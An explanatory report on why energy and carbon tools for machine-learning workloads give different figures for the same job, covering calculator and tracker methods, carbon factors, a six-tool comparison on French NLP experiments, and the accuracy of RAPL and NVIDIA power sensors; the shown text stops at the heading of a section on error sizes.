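# Why energy and carbon tools disagree about the same machine-learning workload, and how to tell which assumptions matter

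## What do energy and carbon tools compute?

Energy and carbon tools for machine learning are websites, programs and measuring devices that report how much electricity a computing job used and how much greenhouse gas came from generating it. Researchers built the best-known ones between 2019 and 2022, when the power use of large neural networks had begun to draw attention but hardly anyone published figures for it. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (2020), Henderson, Hu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper measured energy in some way and none gave carbon emissions, although 45 reported a running time and 46 named their hardware.

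Every tool assesses a workload, which is a defined piece of computing such as one training run or one chatbot answer. Two tools often give different numbers for the same workload. All the tools use nearly the same arithmetic, so the differences must come from the inputs each tool uses.

### Power, energy and the emissions formula

Power is the rate at which a device draws electricity at a given moment, measured in watts (joules per second). Energy is power added up over time, and carbon estimates usually measure it in kilowatt-hours (kWh). For example, a 200-watt device uses 1 kWh in five hours. Calculating a chip's energy use therefore requires knowing how long it runs as well as its wattage.

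CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the documentation of an open-source tool described below, sets out the calculation in a form that fits most of the others:

**emissions = Σ (component power × time step) × PUE × carbon intensity**

To calculate a workload's energy use, a tool divides the run into short time steps and counts certain parts of the machine, typically the graphics card (GPU), the main processor (CPU) and the memory. It multiplies each part's power in each step by the length of the step, then adds the results for all parts and steps.

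Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Multiplying a workload's computing energy by PUE adds its share of cooling, power delivery and lighting. A PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. *Green Algorithms* (Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye, 2020) gives a world average of 1.67 for 2019 and 1.10 for Google's data centres.

Carbon intensity, also called the carbon factor, is the number of grams of CO2-equivalent attributed to each kilowatt-hour of electricity. CO2-equivalent puts several greenhouse gases on one scale by their warming effect, which Lannelongue and colleagues calculate over a hundred years. The carbon intensities they list range from 19 grams per kilowatt-hour in Switzerland, where hydropower dominates, to 880 in Australia, which relied mainly on coal and gas. Tools can use different kinds of carbon factor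 for the same grid.

PUE and carbon intensity are multipliers, so an error in either one changes the result by the same proportion for every job. But the sum depends on the estimate's measurement boundary, which is the list of equipment and activities whose energy it covers. The formula leaves out embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware, though an analyst can assign part of them to each workload. Henderson and colleagues left them out because they found it hard to assign a share of a chip's manufacturing emissions to a single experiment.

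### Where the power figure comes from

A tool can read a component's power or assume it. Tools that assume it usually start from thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rating, in watts, of how much heat a chip's cooling system must remove. Lannelongue and colleagues acknowledge that TDP does not directly measure power consumption, but use it because it is commonly considered a reasonable approximation. Some tools then scale TDP by utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity or time reported as busy. Utilisation is not the same as the fraction of maximum power the chip draws, so a processor that is busy half the time need not draw half its TDP.

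Tools get their readings through two main interfaces. RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) is the set of energy counters built into Intel and AMD processors. Each counter holds a running total, so software reads it twice and subtracts to get the energy used in between. On many Linux systems only an administrator can open the files that hold these totals. NVML (NVIDIA Management Library) reports the power and energy use of NVIDIA graphics cards. Both interfaces have faults, which a later section covers.

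Both interfaces also cover whole devices rather than single programs. Henderson and colleagues found that if two experiments ran on one computer and each was assigned the full RAPL figure, the processor's energy would be counted twice. They instead divided the processor's power draw according to each program's share of its activity, so a program responsible for 25% of the activity is assigned 25% of the power.

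A tool can also report either total or dynamic energy. Total energy is everything the machine used during the run, and dynamic energy is that amount minus what the machine would have used idle. Dynamic energy suits someone who wants to know how much a job added to the consumption of a computer that stays on anyway. In *Carbontracker*, Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) argue for the total. They reason that shared clusters and cloud machines would not have to exist without users, so whoever reserves one should also account for the energy it uses idle. They also had a practical reason, which was that software cannot measure idle power separately and a list of idle figures for every component would be hard to keep current. Their first argument is strongest for a machine reserved for one job and weaker for a desktop computer that would have been left on anyway.

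### Calculators

A calculator estimates energy from what the user enters, without measuring the run. It uses a constant power figure, so the sum in the formula becomes watts multiplied by hours.

The simplest well-known example is the Machine Learning Emissions Calculator, usually called ML CO2 Impact, which Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues presented in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019). The user selects a type of graphics card, a number of hours, and either a location or a cloud provider and region. The website multiplies the card's TDP by the hours and then by the carbon intensity of the local grid. It treats the card as fully loaded throughout, leaves out the processor and memory, and applies no PUE. Its makers called it an approximation and said their core goal was to raise awareness. As of May 2025, the calculator's code had not changed for about seven months,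 according to *mlco2*, a page in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

Lannelongue and colleagues, working in Cambridge and Melbourne, built Green Algorithms for any kind of computing, from weather forecasts to genetics. They released it in 2020 and published the method in a journal in 2021. The energy formula has more terms:

**E = t × (n_c × P_c × u_c + n_m × P_m) × PUE × 0.001**

Here t is the running time in hours, n_c the number of processor or graphics cores, P_c the power of one core in watts (the TDP divided by the number of cores) and u_c the utilisation, which the calculator sets to 1 if the user does not know it. The memory term multiplies the gigabytes of memory available, n_m, by a fixed P_m of 0.3725 watts per gigabyte. The 0.001 converts watt-hours to kilowatt-hours. The formula omits storage because a gigabyte of disk is estimated to draw about 0.006 watts, far less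 than a gigabyte of memory.

The calculator also offers a "pragmatic scaling factor", which multiplies the result by the number of times the user ran the computation. Lannelongue and colleagues estimated about 49 kg of CO2-equivalent for one physics simulation that ran for three weeks on 24 processing threads. The study needed eleven such runs, for a total of about 544 kg. Either figure is correct, depending on whether the workload is defined as one run or all eleven.

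### Trackers

A tracker is software that runs in the background throughout a workload and repeatedly reads or estimates how much power the machine's components draw. The user adds a few lines of code to start it.

Henderson and colleagues at Stanford, Facebook and Mila introduced Experiment Impact Tracker in 2020. It takes processor and memory power from RAPL or a similar Intel program and graphics-card power from NVIDIA's command-line utility, then applies the crediting by program described above. Its development has ended. According to Ecosyste.ms' *experiment-impact-tracker*, the owner has archived the code, which last changed in January 2024.

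Anthony and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen released Carbontracker the same year. It reads RAPL and NVML, averages each device's power over an epoch (one pass through the training data), multiplies by the epoch's duration and adds up the epochs. Its distinctive feature is that, after the first epoch, it predicts the energy and emissions of the whole training run, so the user can stop the job if either looks too high. In a sample run, the forecast was 1.16 kWh and the final total was 1.33 kWh. Carbontracker is still in development, with 22 code changes in the year to April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *carbontracker*.

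CodeCarbon also dates from 2020 and shares a GitHub account, mlco2, with the ML CO2 Impact calculator. It samples power every 15 seconds by default. With the right permissions, it reads processor power through RAPL and NVIDIA graphics card power through NVML. If it cannot read processor power, it estimates it with a model based on TDP. It usually estimates memory power from the likely number of memory modules. In "process" mode, it counts only the user's program's share of processor and memory power, but still counts all of the graphics card's power. PUE is 1.0 unless the user changes it. CodeCarbon is actively maintained, and Ecosyste.ms counted 58 tagged versions in October 2025 and 70 by May 2026.

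Budennyy, Lazarev and colleagues (2022, *Eco2AI*) developed the newest of the four tools, Eco2AI, at the Russian bank Sber and the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow. It reads the power of graphics cards through NVML but only estimates the processor's power. To do this, it looks up the processor's TDP in a table of more than 3,000 models and multiplies it by the load that the user's program places on the chip. For memory it assumes 0.375 watts per gigabyte, almost the same constant as in Green Algorithms, but applies it to the memory the program occupies, not to all the memory available. For a program that occupies 4 of 32 gigabytes, Eco2AI estimates 1.5 watts and Green Algorithms 11.9. Ecosyste.ms' *eco2ai* lists the latest release, 0.3.12, as more than a year old.

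Software is called a "tracker" because of when it runs, and its figures may be measured or estimated. A single Eco2AI report combines a measured graphics-card figure with a processor figure estimated from a rated value, much as in a calculator. CodeCarbon measures or estimates the processor figure, depending on the machine.

### Power meters, and estimates without a machine

An external power meter sits between the machine and its electricity supply and measures the power drawn by the whole machine, including fans, disks, circuit boards and losses in the power supply. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) point out in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* that such a meter cannot divide the total among components or separate one program from another, so the figure includes any other job running on the same machine. Meters also differ in how often they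 record. In their study, one logged every second and others every minute, and a one-minute interval is coarse for a job that lasts about a minute.

Meters range from equipment in research clusters to consumer smart plugs. The program *EMERS* (2024) connects a smart plug to experiments on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, and reports how much energy the experiments use. A meter supplies only the energy part of the formula, so the user has to add PUE and carbon intensity.

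None of these methods works for a person who sends a question to a commercial chatbot, because the machine belongs to someone else and may serve many customers at once. Developers have written estimators for this case that assign an amount of energy to each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes), with more for larger models, and multiply it by the number of tokens in the answer. EcoLogits is the main open-source example. The awesome.facts.dev directory page for *experiment-impact-tracker* describes EcoLogits as a tracker of generative models used "through APIs", the interfaces that let programs call each other over a network. EcoLogits observes the request and the reply but not the hardware, so it is closer to what this report calls a calculator. The project began with the French group Data For Good and, according to Ecosyste.ms, is now in the same GitHub account as CodeCarbon.

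### One job, several figures

The following example is invented. A researcher trains a model for ten hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card whose TDP is 300 watts. During the run, the card draws 220 watts on average and the processor draws 40. The tracker estimates that the memory draws 20 watts. Fans, circuit board, disk and power-supply losses bring the draw at the wall to 340 watts. The machine draws 80 watts when idle. The computer stands under a desk, so PUE is 1, and all the tools use a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

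| Source of the figure | Average power used | Energy over ten hours | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator (graphics card only) | 300 W | 3.0 kWh | 1.20 kg |
| Tracker (card, processor, memory) | 280 W | 2.8 kWh | 1.12 kg |
| Wall meter, total energy | 340 W | 3.4 kWh | 1.36 kg |
| Wall meter, dynamic energy | 260 W | 2.6 kWh | 1.04 kg |

The calculator's estimate is only 0.2 kWh higher than the tracker's because two larger differences partly cancel. The calculator assumes that the card ran at its TDP, which adds 0.8 kWh that the card did not draw, and it leaves out the processor and memory, which used 0.6 kWh. On a job that kept the card at full power, only the second difference would remain, and the calculator's estimate would be lower than the tracker's.

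The tracker and the meter differ for another reason, which is that the meter also covers equipment the tracker doesn't measure. That equipment accounts for the 0.6 kWh difference, which would remain even if every reading inside the machine were perfect. Subtracting ten hours of idle draw lowers the meter's total by 0.8 kWh, putting it below the tracker's figure even though the meter covers more equipment.

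A second calculator would widen the spread. Suppose the researcher enters the same job in Green Algorithms, with an eight-core processor rated at 65 watts and 32 gigabytes of memory, and leaves utilisation at 100%. The power is 300 + 65 + 11.9 watts, or about 3.8 kWh over the ten hours. If the researcher forgets that the computer is under a desk and leaves PUE at the default of 1.67, the result is 6.3 kWh and 2.5 kg, more than twice what the first calculator gives for the same card and running time.

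## How far apart were six tools on the same language task?

The energy figures in that invented example run from 2.6 to 6.3 kWh. In *Evaluating the carbon footprint of NLP methods*, Bannour, Ghannay and colleagues (2021) looked for similar gaps in real jobs by comparing six tools on the same natural language processing (NLP) experiments. Researchers still cite the study as a comparison of tools, for example in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025).

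### Choosing the tools

The researchers began with three programs shortlisted by EcoInfo, a French group that studies the environmental impact of computing: Experiment Impact Tracker, Carbontracker and pyJoules. They looked up the papers that cited these programs and repeated the search for every new tool they selected. After removing duplicates, they had 85 publications. In 43 of these, the authors only discussed carbon measurement, and in 27 they used one of the selected tools to measure an experiment.

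The researchers considered only tools that were free, ran on a Mac or Linux machine, suited language experiments, had a scientific publication and reported CO2-equivalent. They excluded pyJoules because it reports only energy. CodeCarbon had no scientific publication yet, so they tested the older ML CO2 Impact calculator instead.

The final six tools were Carbontracker, Experiment Impact Tracker, ML CO2 Impact, Green Algorithms, and two Python packages, Energy Usage and Cumulator. Energy Usage, which Lottick and colleagues developed in 2019, reads the processor through RAPL and the graphics card through NVIDIA's command-line utility. According to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *energyusage*, it also records the computer's power for ten seconds before the job starts and subtracts that baseline, so its result is dynamic energy.

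Cumulator, a Swiss tool, runs alongside the job but only to time it. It then calculates emissions from the run time and its settings for power and carbon intensity. The defaults, listed in PyPI's *CUMULATOR*, are 250 watts for "a typical GPU" and 447 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the European Union average for 2014. Cumulator can also add an estimate for data sent over a network.

### The experiments

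Bannour and colleagues trained two neural networks for named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and sorting them by type, such as people, places or medicines. The smaller network follows a 2016 design by Ma and Hovy and finds only names that do not overlap. The larger one follows a 2020 design by Yu and colleagues and can also find a name inside another name, such as "Paris" in "University of Paris". This network represents words with CamemBERT, a French language model that other researchers had already trained.

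Each network learned from three French datasets. French Press, a collection of broadcast news, has about 1.35 million tokens. EMEA and MEDLINE, the two parts of a medical collection, have about 40,000 and 32,000. The researchers kept the datasets modest so that the test would not cause much pollution.

The training runs used two set-ups, both in France. One was a laboratory server with two NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, and the other was a shared computing facility with 43 cards, including the more powerful V100. Two models were each trained on three datasets on both set-ups, making twelve runs. The longest run took 2 hours and 44 minutes, for the larger model on the French Press dataset on the laboratory server.

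### Results for the longest run

The table gives the published energy and carbon figures for that run. The fourth column shows the carbon factor each tool in effect applied, calculated by dividing the grams by the kilowatt-hours. The last column shows the factor that Bannour and colleagues say the tool used for France.

| Tool | Energy (kWh) | CO2-equivalent (g) | Implied factor (g/kWh) | Stated factor (g/kWh) |
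|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbontracker | 0.809 | 238 | 294 | 294 |
| Experiment Impact Tracker | 1.399 | 78 | 56 | 47.6 |
| ML CO2 Impact | 0.68 | 290 | 426 | 432 |
| Green Algorithms | 1.38 | 350 | 254 | 39 |
| Energy Usage | 0.00117 | 0.496 | 424 | 424 |
| Cumulator | not given | 302 | – | not given |

The implied factors come from dividing the carbon figures in the published tables by the energy figures. The researchers don't report these factors themselves. The paper's text mistakenly swaps the references to the two tables, citing the energy table for carbon and the carbon table for energy. The division reproduces the stated factors for Carbontracker and Energy Usage almost exactly, which confirms that the tables' captions and units are correct.

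Apart from Energy Usage, which clearly malfunctioned (as explained below), four tools gave an energy figure. The highest, 1.399 kWh, is about twice the lowest, 0.68 kWh. The four tools' carbon figures differ by a factor of 4.5, from 78 to 350 grams. Experiment Impact Tracker reported the most energy but the least carbon, while ML CO2 Impact reported the least energy and the second most carbon.

Cumulator's missing energy figure can be reconstructed as 250 watts for 2 hours and 44 minutes, or 0.68 kWh. At 447 grams per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would be about 305 grams, close to the published 302.

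### The carbon factors for France

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, so its carbon factor is low. Bannour and colleagues put it at around 30 to 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, using the website electricityMap. They set the location to France, following each tool's instructions, but most of the tools applied a factor several times higher.

Carbontracker could look up live data for some places, but in these runs it used the 2017 average for the 28 countries then in the European Union. ML CO2 Impact used its default of 432 grams. Energy Usage had figures for France, but its developers based them on the country's mix of all energy, not only electricity, and acknowledge on Ecosyste.ms that the two can differ. The wider mix includes petrol for cars and gas for heating, which probably explains why the tool's factor for France was more than ten times too high.

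The researchers checked the sources that the tools cited and found 53 grams for 2018, 39 in the 2020 data and 31 on electricityMap at the time of the experiments. A later section explains why such values differ, but they are much closer to one another than to 294 or 432. In a 2024 tutorial, *Integrating carbon footprint information in research papers*, two of the same researchers and a colleague (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat) list a wrong carbon factor as the first pitfall in using these tools and give 20 to 100 grams as the plausible range for France.

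If the same carbon factor, 39 grams per kilowatt-hour, is applied to every tool's energy figure, Carbontracker's result becomes 32 grams, Experiment Impact Tracker's 55, ML CO2 Impact's 27 and Green Algorithms' 54. The spread in carbon shrinks to twofold, the same as the spread in energy, and Experiment Impact Tracker moves from the lowest of the four to the highest.

ML CO2 Impact's emissions were high because of its carbon factor; its energy figure was the lowest of the four. This weakens one of the researchers' explanations. They were not surprised that the two online calculators gave higher emissions than the other tools, because calculators estimate energy rather than measure it.

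### The puzzle of Green Algorithms

According to Bannour and colleagues, Green Algorithms used 39 grams per kilowatt-hour for France. At that factor, 1.38 kWh would produce 54 grams, but the published figure is 350. A misprint is unlikely, because the implied factor is between 253 and 255 for all four French Press runs.

In the original Green Algorithms paper, Lannelongue and colleagues estimated that a British weather-forecasting centre emits 298,915 grams a day from 128 machines, each with 36 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Intel rates the processors at 120 watts per 18 cores, and the centre's PUE is 1.45, so it uses about 1,175 kWh a day. Dividing the emissions by that energy gives a British factor of 254 grams per kWh. The researchers in Paris may therefore have run the online form with the United Kingdom selected, although their paper gives France as the location.

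The same kind of arithmetic explains the gap in energy between the two calculators. Both assume constant power, so the energy they estimate for jobs on the same card should be proportional to running time. On the server, the larger model took 2.8 times as long as the smaller one to train on French Press, but its estimated energy was 2.3 times as high in ML CO2 Impact and 3.4 times as high in Green Algorithms.

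Those ratios fit a mix-up between the GTX 1080 Ti, rated at 250 watts, and the V100, which both calculators appear to have treated as a 300-watt card. ML CO2 Impact's figures match 250 watts for the larger model and 300 for the smaller, and Green Algorithms' figures match the reverse. If so, Green Algorithms' 1.38 kWh is double ML CO2 Impact's 0.68 kWh mainly because Green Algorithms applied a PUE of 1.67, which ML CO2 Impact did not, and used a card rating 20% too high. Morand and colleagues list wrong hardware specifications as a pitfall.

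Bannour and colleagues also note that the calculators did not always list the right hardware. ML CO2 Impact listed two versions of the V100 graphics card, but not the one installed at the facility, and Green Algorithms listed only a generic V100. Green Algorithms also could not yet combine a processor and a graphics card in one estimate.

### Two trackers that changed places

Carbontracker and Experiment Impact Tracker both read power from the machine. Experiment Impact Tracker's energy figure was 73% higher than Carbontracker's for the larger model on French Press, and 30% lower for the smaller model on the same server. Bannour and colleagues still describe the two tools' results as similar.

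A fixed multiplier such as PUE cannot explain that reversal. The trackers treat shared machines differently, since Experiment Impact Tracker assigns each program a share of the processor's power. In their talk slides, the researchers list tools "not adapted to a multi-user setting" among a few reasons for the spread. They do not say what else was running on the server, so the cause remains unknown.

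### Faulty readings and zeros

Energy Usage reported less than a thousandth of the energy that Experiment Impact Tracker did. Bannour and colleagues suspected that a bug made it omit the graphics card, and they told its developers. Such a bug may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the tool's 0.00117 kWh averages only 0.4 watts over the run, which is implausibly little even for the processor alone. For the smaller model on French Press, the tool's figure averages 12 watts, which is believable for a processor after subtracting its idle power.

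As a result, Energy Usage reported lower emissions for the larger model than for the smaller one, 0.5 grams against 5.1. The researchers write that the larger model's better accuracy came with a higher environmental impact "as measured by all tools", but their tables show this for only five of the six.

The smaller model took only two to three minutes to train on each medical dataset, and several tools reported zero emissions for these runs. The researchers concluded that these tools were not sensitive enough for small jobs. For ML CO2 Impact, the more likely reason is rounding. All its figures for the larger model are multiples of 10 grams, as they would be if the website rounded to a hundredth of a kilogram. A job that emits 4 grams would then appear as zero. The researchers used the published formula to get more precise results.

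Dividing grams by kilowatt-hours also reveals probable misprints among the short runs. Experiment Impact Tracker's figures for the larger model on the server are 30 grams from 0.053 kWh for EMEA and 30 grams from 0.045 kWh for MEDLINE. These imply about 570 and 670 grams per kWh, compared with 56 for the French Press run. A misplaced decimal point in each case would explain the difference.

### Disagreement without a meter

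Bannour and colleagues did not connect an external power meter to either set-up, so their results show how far the tools disagreed about energy, but not which tool came closest to the electricity actually used. Morand and colleagues later called a meter feasible in theory but impractical. Other researchers have since tested some of these tools against meters, and a later section covers their results.

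Agreement between tools does not settle the question either. ML CO2 Impact and Cumulator both report 0.68 kWh, but only because they both multiply the running time by 250 watts. Green Algorithms and Experiment Impact Tracker are within 2% of each other at about 1.4 kWh, but one of those figures probably includes the wrong card. The paper also gives only one figure per tool for each run, with no repeats, so it does not show how much a tool's result would vary between runs.

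The carbon factors, however, can be checked without a meter. A factor of 294 or 432 grams was wrong for French electricity, regardless of how much the server used.

The tools agreed better on comparisons than on absolute amounts. For the larger model on French Press, all except Energy Usage gave emissions 14% to 38% lower at the shared facility than on the laboratory server. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) describes a similar result from Verma and colleagues (2024), who found that tools including Carbontracker and Eco2AI gave different absolute figures but consistent trends across model families. One tool can therefore help someone choose between two models or two machines even if its absolute figures are unreliable, provided the settings stay the same. The size of a difference is less reliable. On the server, the larger model used 6.7 times as much energy as the smaller one according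 to Experiment Impact Tracker, but 2.7 times as much according to Carbontracker.

### Which of the six are still in use

Two of the six tools, Carbontracker and Green Algorithms, are still in active development and have since changed how they handle carbon factors. When Carbontracker cannot get live data, it now uses an average for the country instead of the whole European Union, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of carbontracker*. Green Algorithms reached version 3.1 in 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Green Algorithms* lists two additions that would have helped in 2021: the website shows the carbon factor it applies, and users can enter their own. Since version 2.0, users can also combine processors and graphics cards.

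ML CO2 Impact is still online, but its developers call it "passively maintained" and are not actively updating its data or code (Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt, *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact*). Cumulator's last listed version dates from February 2022, and its code last changed in September 2023 (*EPFLiGHT/cumulator*). Experiment Impact Tracker is no longer in development, but Ecosyste.ms counted 5,286 downloads of it in one month of 2026.

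The developers of Energy Usage have stopped maintaining it and direct users to CodeCarbon, which was too new for the 2021 comparison. CodeCarbon had about 236,000 downloads in 30 days in 2026, including automated ones, according to pepy.tech's *codecarbon* page. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still compares the features of all six original tools, with CodeCarbon as a seventh, but uses CodeCarbon for its own measurements.

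## How accurate are the power sensors inside the machine?

Carbontracker's and Experiment Impact Tracker's energy figures for the same workload differed by 73%. The sensor could have misreported the power, or the software could have taken too few readings or added them up wrongly. Researchers have found both kinds of fault, and the software faults are often larger.

### From readings to energy

Some sensors keep a running total of energy, so the tracker only has to subtract the first reading from the last. If the counter goes from 5,000,000 to 5,180,000 joules, the component used 180,000 joules, or 0.05 kWh. This figure already accounts for any changes in power between the two readings.

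Other sensors report only the power at the moment they are read, so the tracker has to add up the energy itself, assuming that power stays constant between readings.

An invented example shows how this can fail when a tracker reads power every 15 seconds. A graphics card draws 300 watts for 5 seconds while it computes, then 60 watts for 10 seconds while it waits for data, and repeats this cycle for ten minutes. Its average power is 140 watts, so it uses 84,000 joules. But the cycle also lasts 15 seconds, so every reading falls at the same point in it. The tracker reports 180,000 joules if that point is in the busy part, and 36,000 if it is in the waiting part. If the wait were 11 seconds instead of 10, each reading would fall one second earlier in the cycle than the last, and after 16 readings (four minutes) their average would be correct.

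A tracker that takes readings at intervals can miss part or all of a short job. For example, a 20-second job at a steady 300 watts uses 6,000 joules. If the tracker takes one reading, after 15 seconds, and applies it to those 15 seconds, it reports 4,500 joules, which is 25% too low. A 10-second job would end before the first reading.

CodeCarbon takes readings every 15 seconds by default, but it avoids these sampling errors on hardware that has an energy counter. According to its documentation, it subtracts successive counter values to get the energy used, then divides by the elapsed time to get average power. When two readings fall very close together, the division can produce absurd power figures (the documentation gives 2.5 million watts as an example), but the energy total can still be right. Carbontracker averages power readings over each epoch, so sampling errors can affect its results.

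### What the RAPL counters cover

RAPL has a separate counter for each "domain", or part of the machine. The Linux documentation does not explain clearly what each domain covers. Raffin and Trystram (2024) worked this out in *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption* by combining Intel's manual with their own experiments.

| Domain | What it covers | Relation to the others |
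|---|---|---|
| Package | The whole processor, including its cores, cache and any built-in graphics | Includes core and uncore |
| Core | The processor cores only | Part of package |
| Uncore | Parts of the processor outside the cores, such as built-in graphics | Part of package |
| DRAM | The memory attached to one processor | Separate from package |
| Platform ("psys") | Depends on the manufacturer; on some laptops, the whole machine | Includes the others |

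Few machines have all five domains. AMD processors from the first four Zen generations have only the package and core domains, and servers have no platform domain.

The RAPL domains overlap, so a program that adds them all counts some energy more than once. CodeCarbon's documentation page *RAPL Metrics* lists readings from a 2025 Intel laptop under load: 24.7 watts for the platform domain, 21.4 for package, 15.4 for core and 0.1 for uncore. These add up to about 61.5 watts, but the battery was supplying only 27 watts.

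DRAM readings often cause confusion. One Linux interface lists DRAM inside the package domain, but Raffin and Trystram tested this and found that the package figure excludes memory. To cover both, a tool must add the two readings. CodeCarbon, however, describes the DRAM domain as the power of the memory controller, not the memory chips, and leaves it out by default.

Readings from the platform domain are no more certain. They matched an external meter on the three recent laptops that Raffin and Trystram tested. In CodeCarbon's test of an older, idle laptop, the platform domain showed 12.2 watts although the battery was supplying only 9.3. CodeCarbon uses the package domain by default.

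Double counting can also occur within a single domain. An AMD Threadripper processor has more than one die (a separate piece of silicon). On a computer with this chip, CodeCarbon found two package counters that both showed the processor's total power, 68 watts. It added them and reported 137 watts, more than the 125 watts the entire computer was drawing from the wall. CodeCarbon now checks for duplicate counters and keeps only one.

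### Counters that start again from zero

A RAPL counter returns to zero after reaching its maximum value and continues counting, with no signal from the processor. According to Intel's manual, which Raffin and Trystram cite, the counter overflows after about 60 seconds under heavy load. The time varies by machine. CodeCarbon gives 234 seconds for the Threadripper at 280 watts, which implies a maximum of about 65,500 joules.

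If the new reading is lower than the previous one, the tracker has to make a correction:

**energy used = current reading − previous reading + C**

C is the counter's maximum value, which depends on the interface the tracker uses. The correction works only if the tracker reads the counter often enough that it cannot overflow twice between readings. If the Threadripper ran at 280 watts for an hour, it would use 1,008,000 joules and its counter would overflow 15 times. A program that read the counter only at the start and end would report about 25,000 joules, or 2.5% of the true amount.

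Raffin and Trystram found overflow bugs in many tools, and some were still unfixed when they wrote. Developers can easily miss the bug because the counter takes much longer to reach its maximum on a lightly loaded machine. On a laptop processor drawing 15 watts, the same counter would take about 73 minutes, which is longer than most tests run.

### Permissions and other software mistakes

Access to the counters is restricted for security reasons, since attackers can use small changes in power to infer secret data. How much permission a tracker needs depends on how it reads them. Raffin and Trystram compared the main routes on Linux:

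- **Processor registers.** The program needs administrator rights or an equivalent permission, which opens all the registers and not only those for energy. The developer also has to know the right addresses and units for each processor model.
- **Power-capping files ("powercap").** The program needs only permission to read one directory. Linux converts the units, but the program has to correct overflows itself. CodeCarbon uses this route.
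- **Performance events ("perf-events").** The program needs a special monitoring permission. Linux corrects the overflows.

Without permission, a tracker has to estimate the processor's power, which the next section covers.

Linux itself can misreport which RAPL domains a processor supports. On the researchers' AMD server, perf-events listed every possible domain and powercap listed two, although only the package domain made sense for that processor. Linux developers fixed the bug in version 6.6, but data centres can take a long time to update.

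Raffin and Trystram also found that tools did not reliably take readings at the requested rate. They modified CodeCarbon and Scaphandre, another open-source tracker, to allow more than one reading a second, then gradually raised the target to 1,000. Scaphandre never exceeded 28 readings a second. Their own program reached 1,000, but only after they gave it a more precise timer and moved the writing of results to a separate thread. A late reading of an energy counter still includes all the energy used, so these delays matter little over a whole training run, but they matter a great deal when measuring a single function within a program.

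Frequent readings also use some computing power. In about a month of tests on an Intel and an AMD server, the researchers found that their program had a negligible effect on running time at 10 readings a second or fewer. At 10 readings a second on the Intel server, the modified CodeCarbon slowed the test programs by 0.5% to 0.8% and the modified Scaphandre by 3% to 4%. Reading a sensor can also change the power it measures. *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, a poster from RWTH Aachen University, describes a server whose graphics card slowed its clock and drew less power once software began reading its sensor.

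### How accurate is RAPL itself?

Raffin and Trystram did not retest the counters' accuracy because they considered earlier validation work sufficient. Steinke (2024), in *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems*, cites studies that found Intel's counters accurate to within 2 watts in 95% of cases.

There is less evidence for AMD processors than for Intel ones. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite a 99% correlation between RAPL and mains power on Intel processors but found no similar study for AMD. The Aachen poster does report that when the load on an AMD server varied, the rise in power shown by the processor's sensors differed from the actual rise. Even for Intel, the high correlation doesn't establish that the readings are accurate, because a counter that always showed half the true power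 would have a correlation of 100%.

### How graphics cards report power

The command-line program nvidia-smi runs on NVML, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, so both use the same sensors. On most cards, the sensor passes the incoming current through a small resistor and calculates the current from the voltage across it. Some old or cheap cards have no such sensor and estimate power from the chip's activity.

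Until March 2023, nvidia-smi reported one power reading. NVIDIA then added two more, an "instant" reading and an "average" over one second. The original reading remains the default, and on most cards since the Ampere generation of 2020 it is also a one-second average. NVIDIA's documentation at the time listed all three as accurate to within 5 watts.

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested these descriptions. They had looked at seven earlier studies that relied on NVIDIA's readings. Five gave no details of the method, and the other two assumed that the sensor sampled power evenly over time.

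The researchers tested more than 70 cards of over 25 models. These covered all twelve generations that support power readings, up to and including Hopper, the H100's generation. The researchers had physical access to about 20 of the cards, which they could connect to a meter between the power supply and the card. The meter recorded 5,000 values a second.

They wrote a program that switches a card rapidly between high and low power, and used it in three experiments:

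1. **How often does the reading change?** They queried nvidia-smi continuously and timed how long each value stayed the same. It was about 20 milliseconds on a V100 and 100 on an A100.
2. **Is the reading right at constant power?** They held the card at seven power levels and compared nvidia-smi with the meter.
3. **How much time does each reading cover?** They alternated high and low power in a cycle as long as the time between updates. A reading that covers the whole cycle should stay flat, halfway between high and low, which is what happened on an RTX 3090. On an A100, the reading swung up and down, so it had to cover only part of the cycle.

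To find the length of that part, they simulated the readings that windows of different lengths would produce from the known power pattern, and looked for the length whose readings best matched nvidia-smi's output. They repeated this 32 times for each of six cycle lengths. For the A100, the window was 25 milliseconds out of every 100. The card's power during the other 75 milliseconds has no effect on the reading.

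| Card and reading | New value every | Time covered by each value |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti, V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| RTX 3090, instant | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, default | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, instant | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |

The GTX 1080 Ti and the V100 are the cards from Bannour and colleagues' comparison, so the sensors there covered half of each run.

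Sampling on the H100 is less clear than on the A100. Yang and colleagues say in their summary that only 25% of the H100's running time is sampled, but their detailed results show this for the instant reading, while the default reading is a one-second average. Elsewhere, they describe the average as a running average of the instant values. If the H100 works this way, each one-second figure combines ten 25-millisecond windows and misses three quarters of the time.

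### The size of the errors

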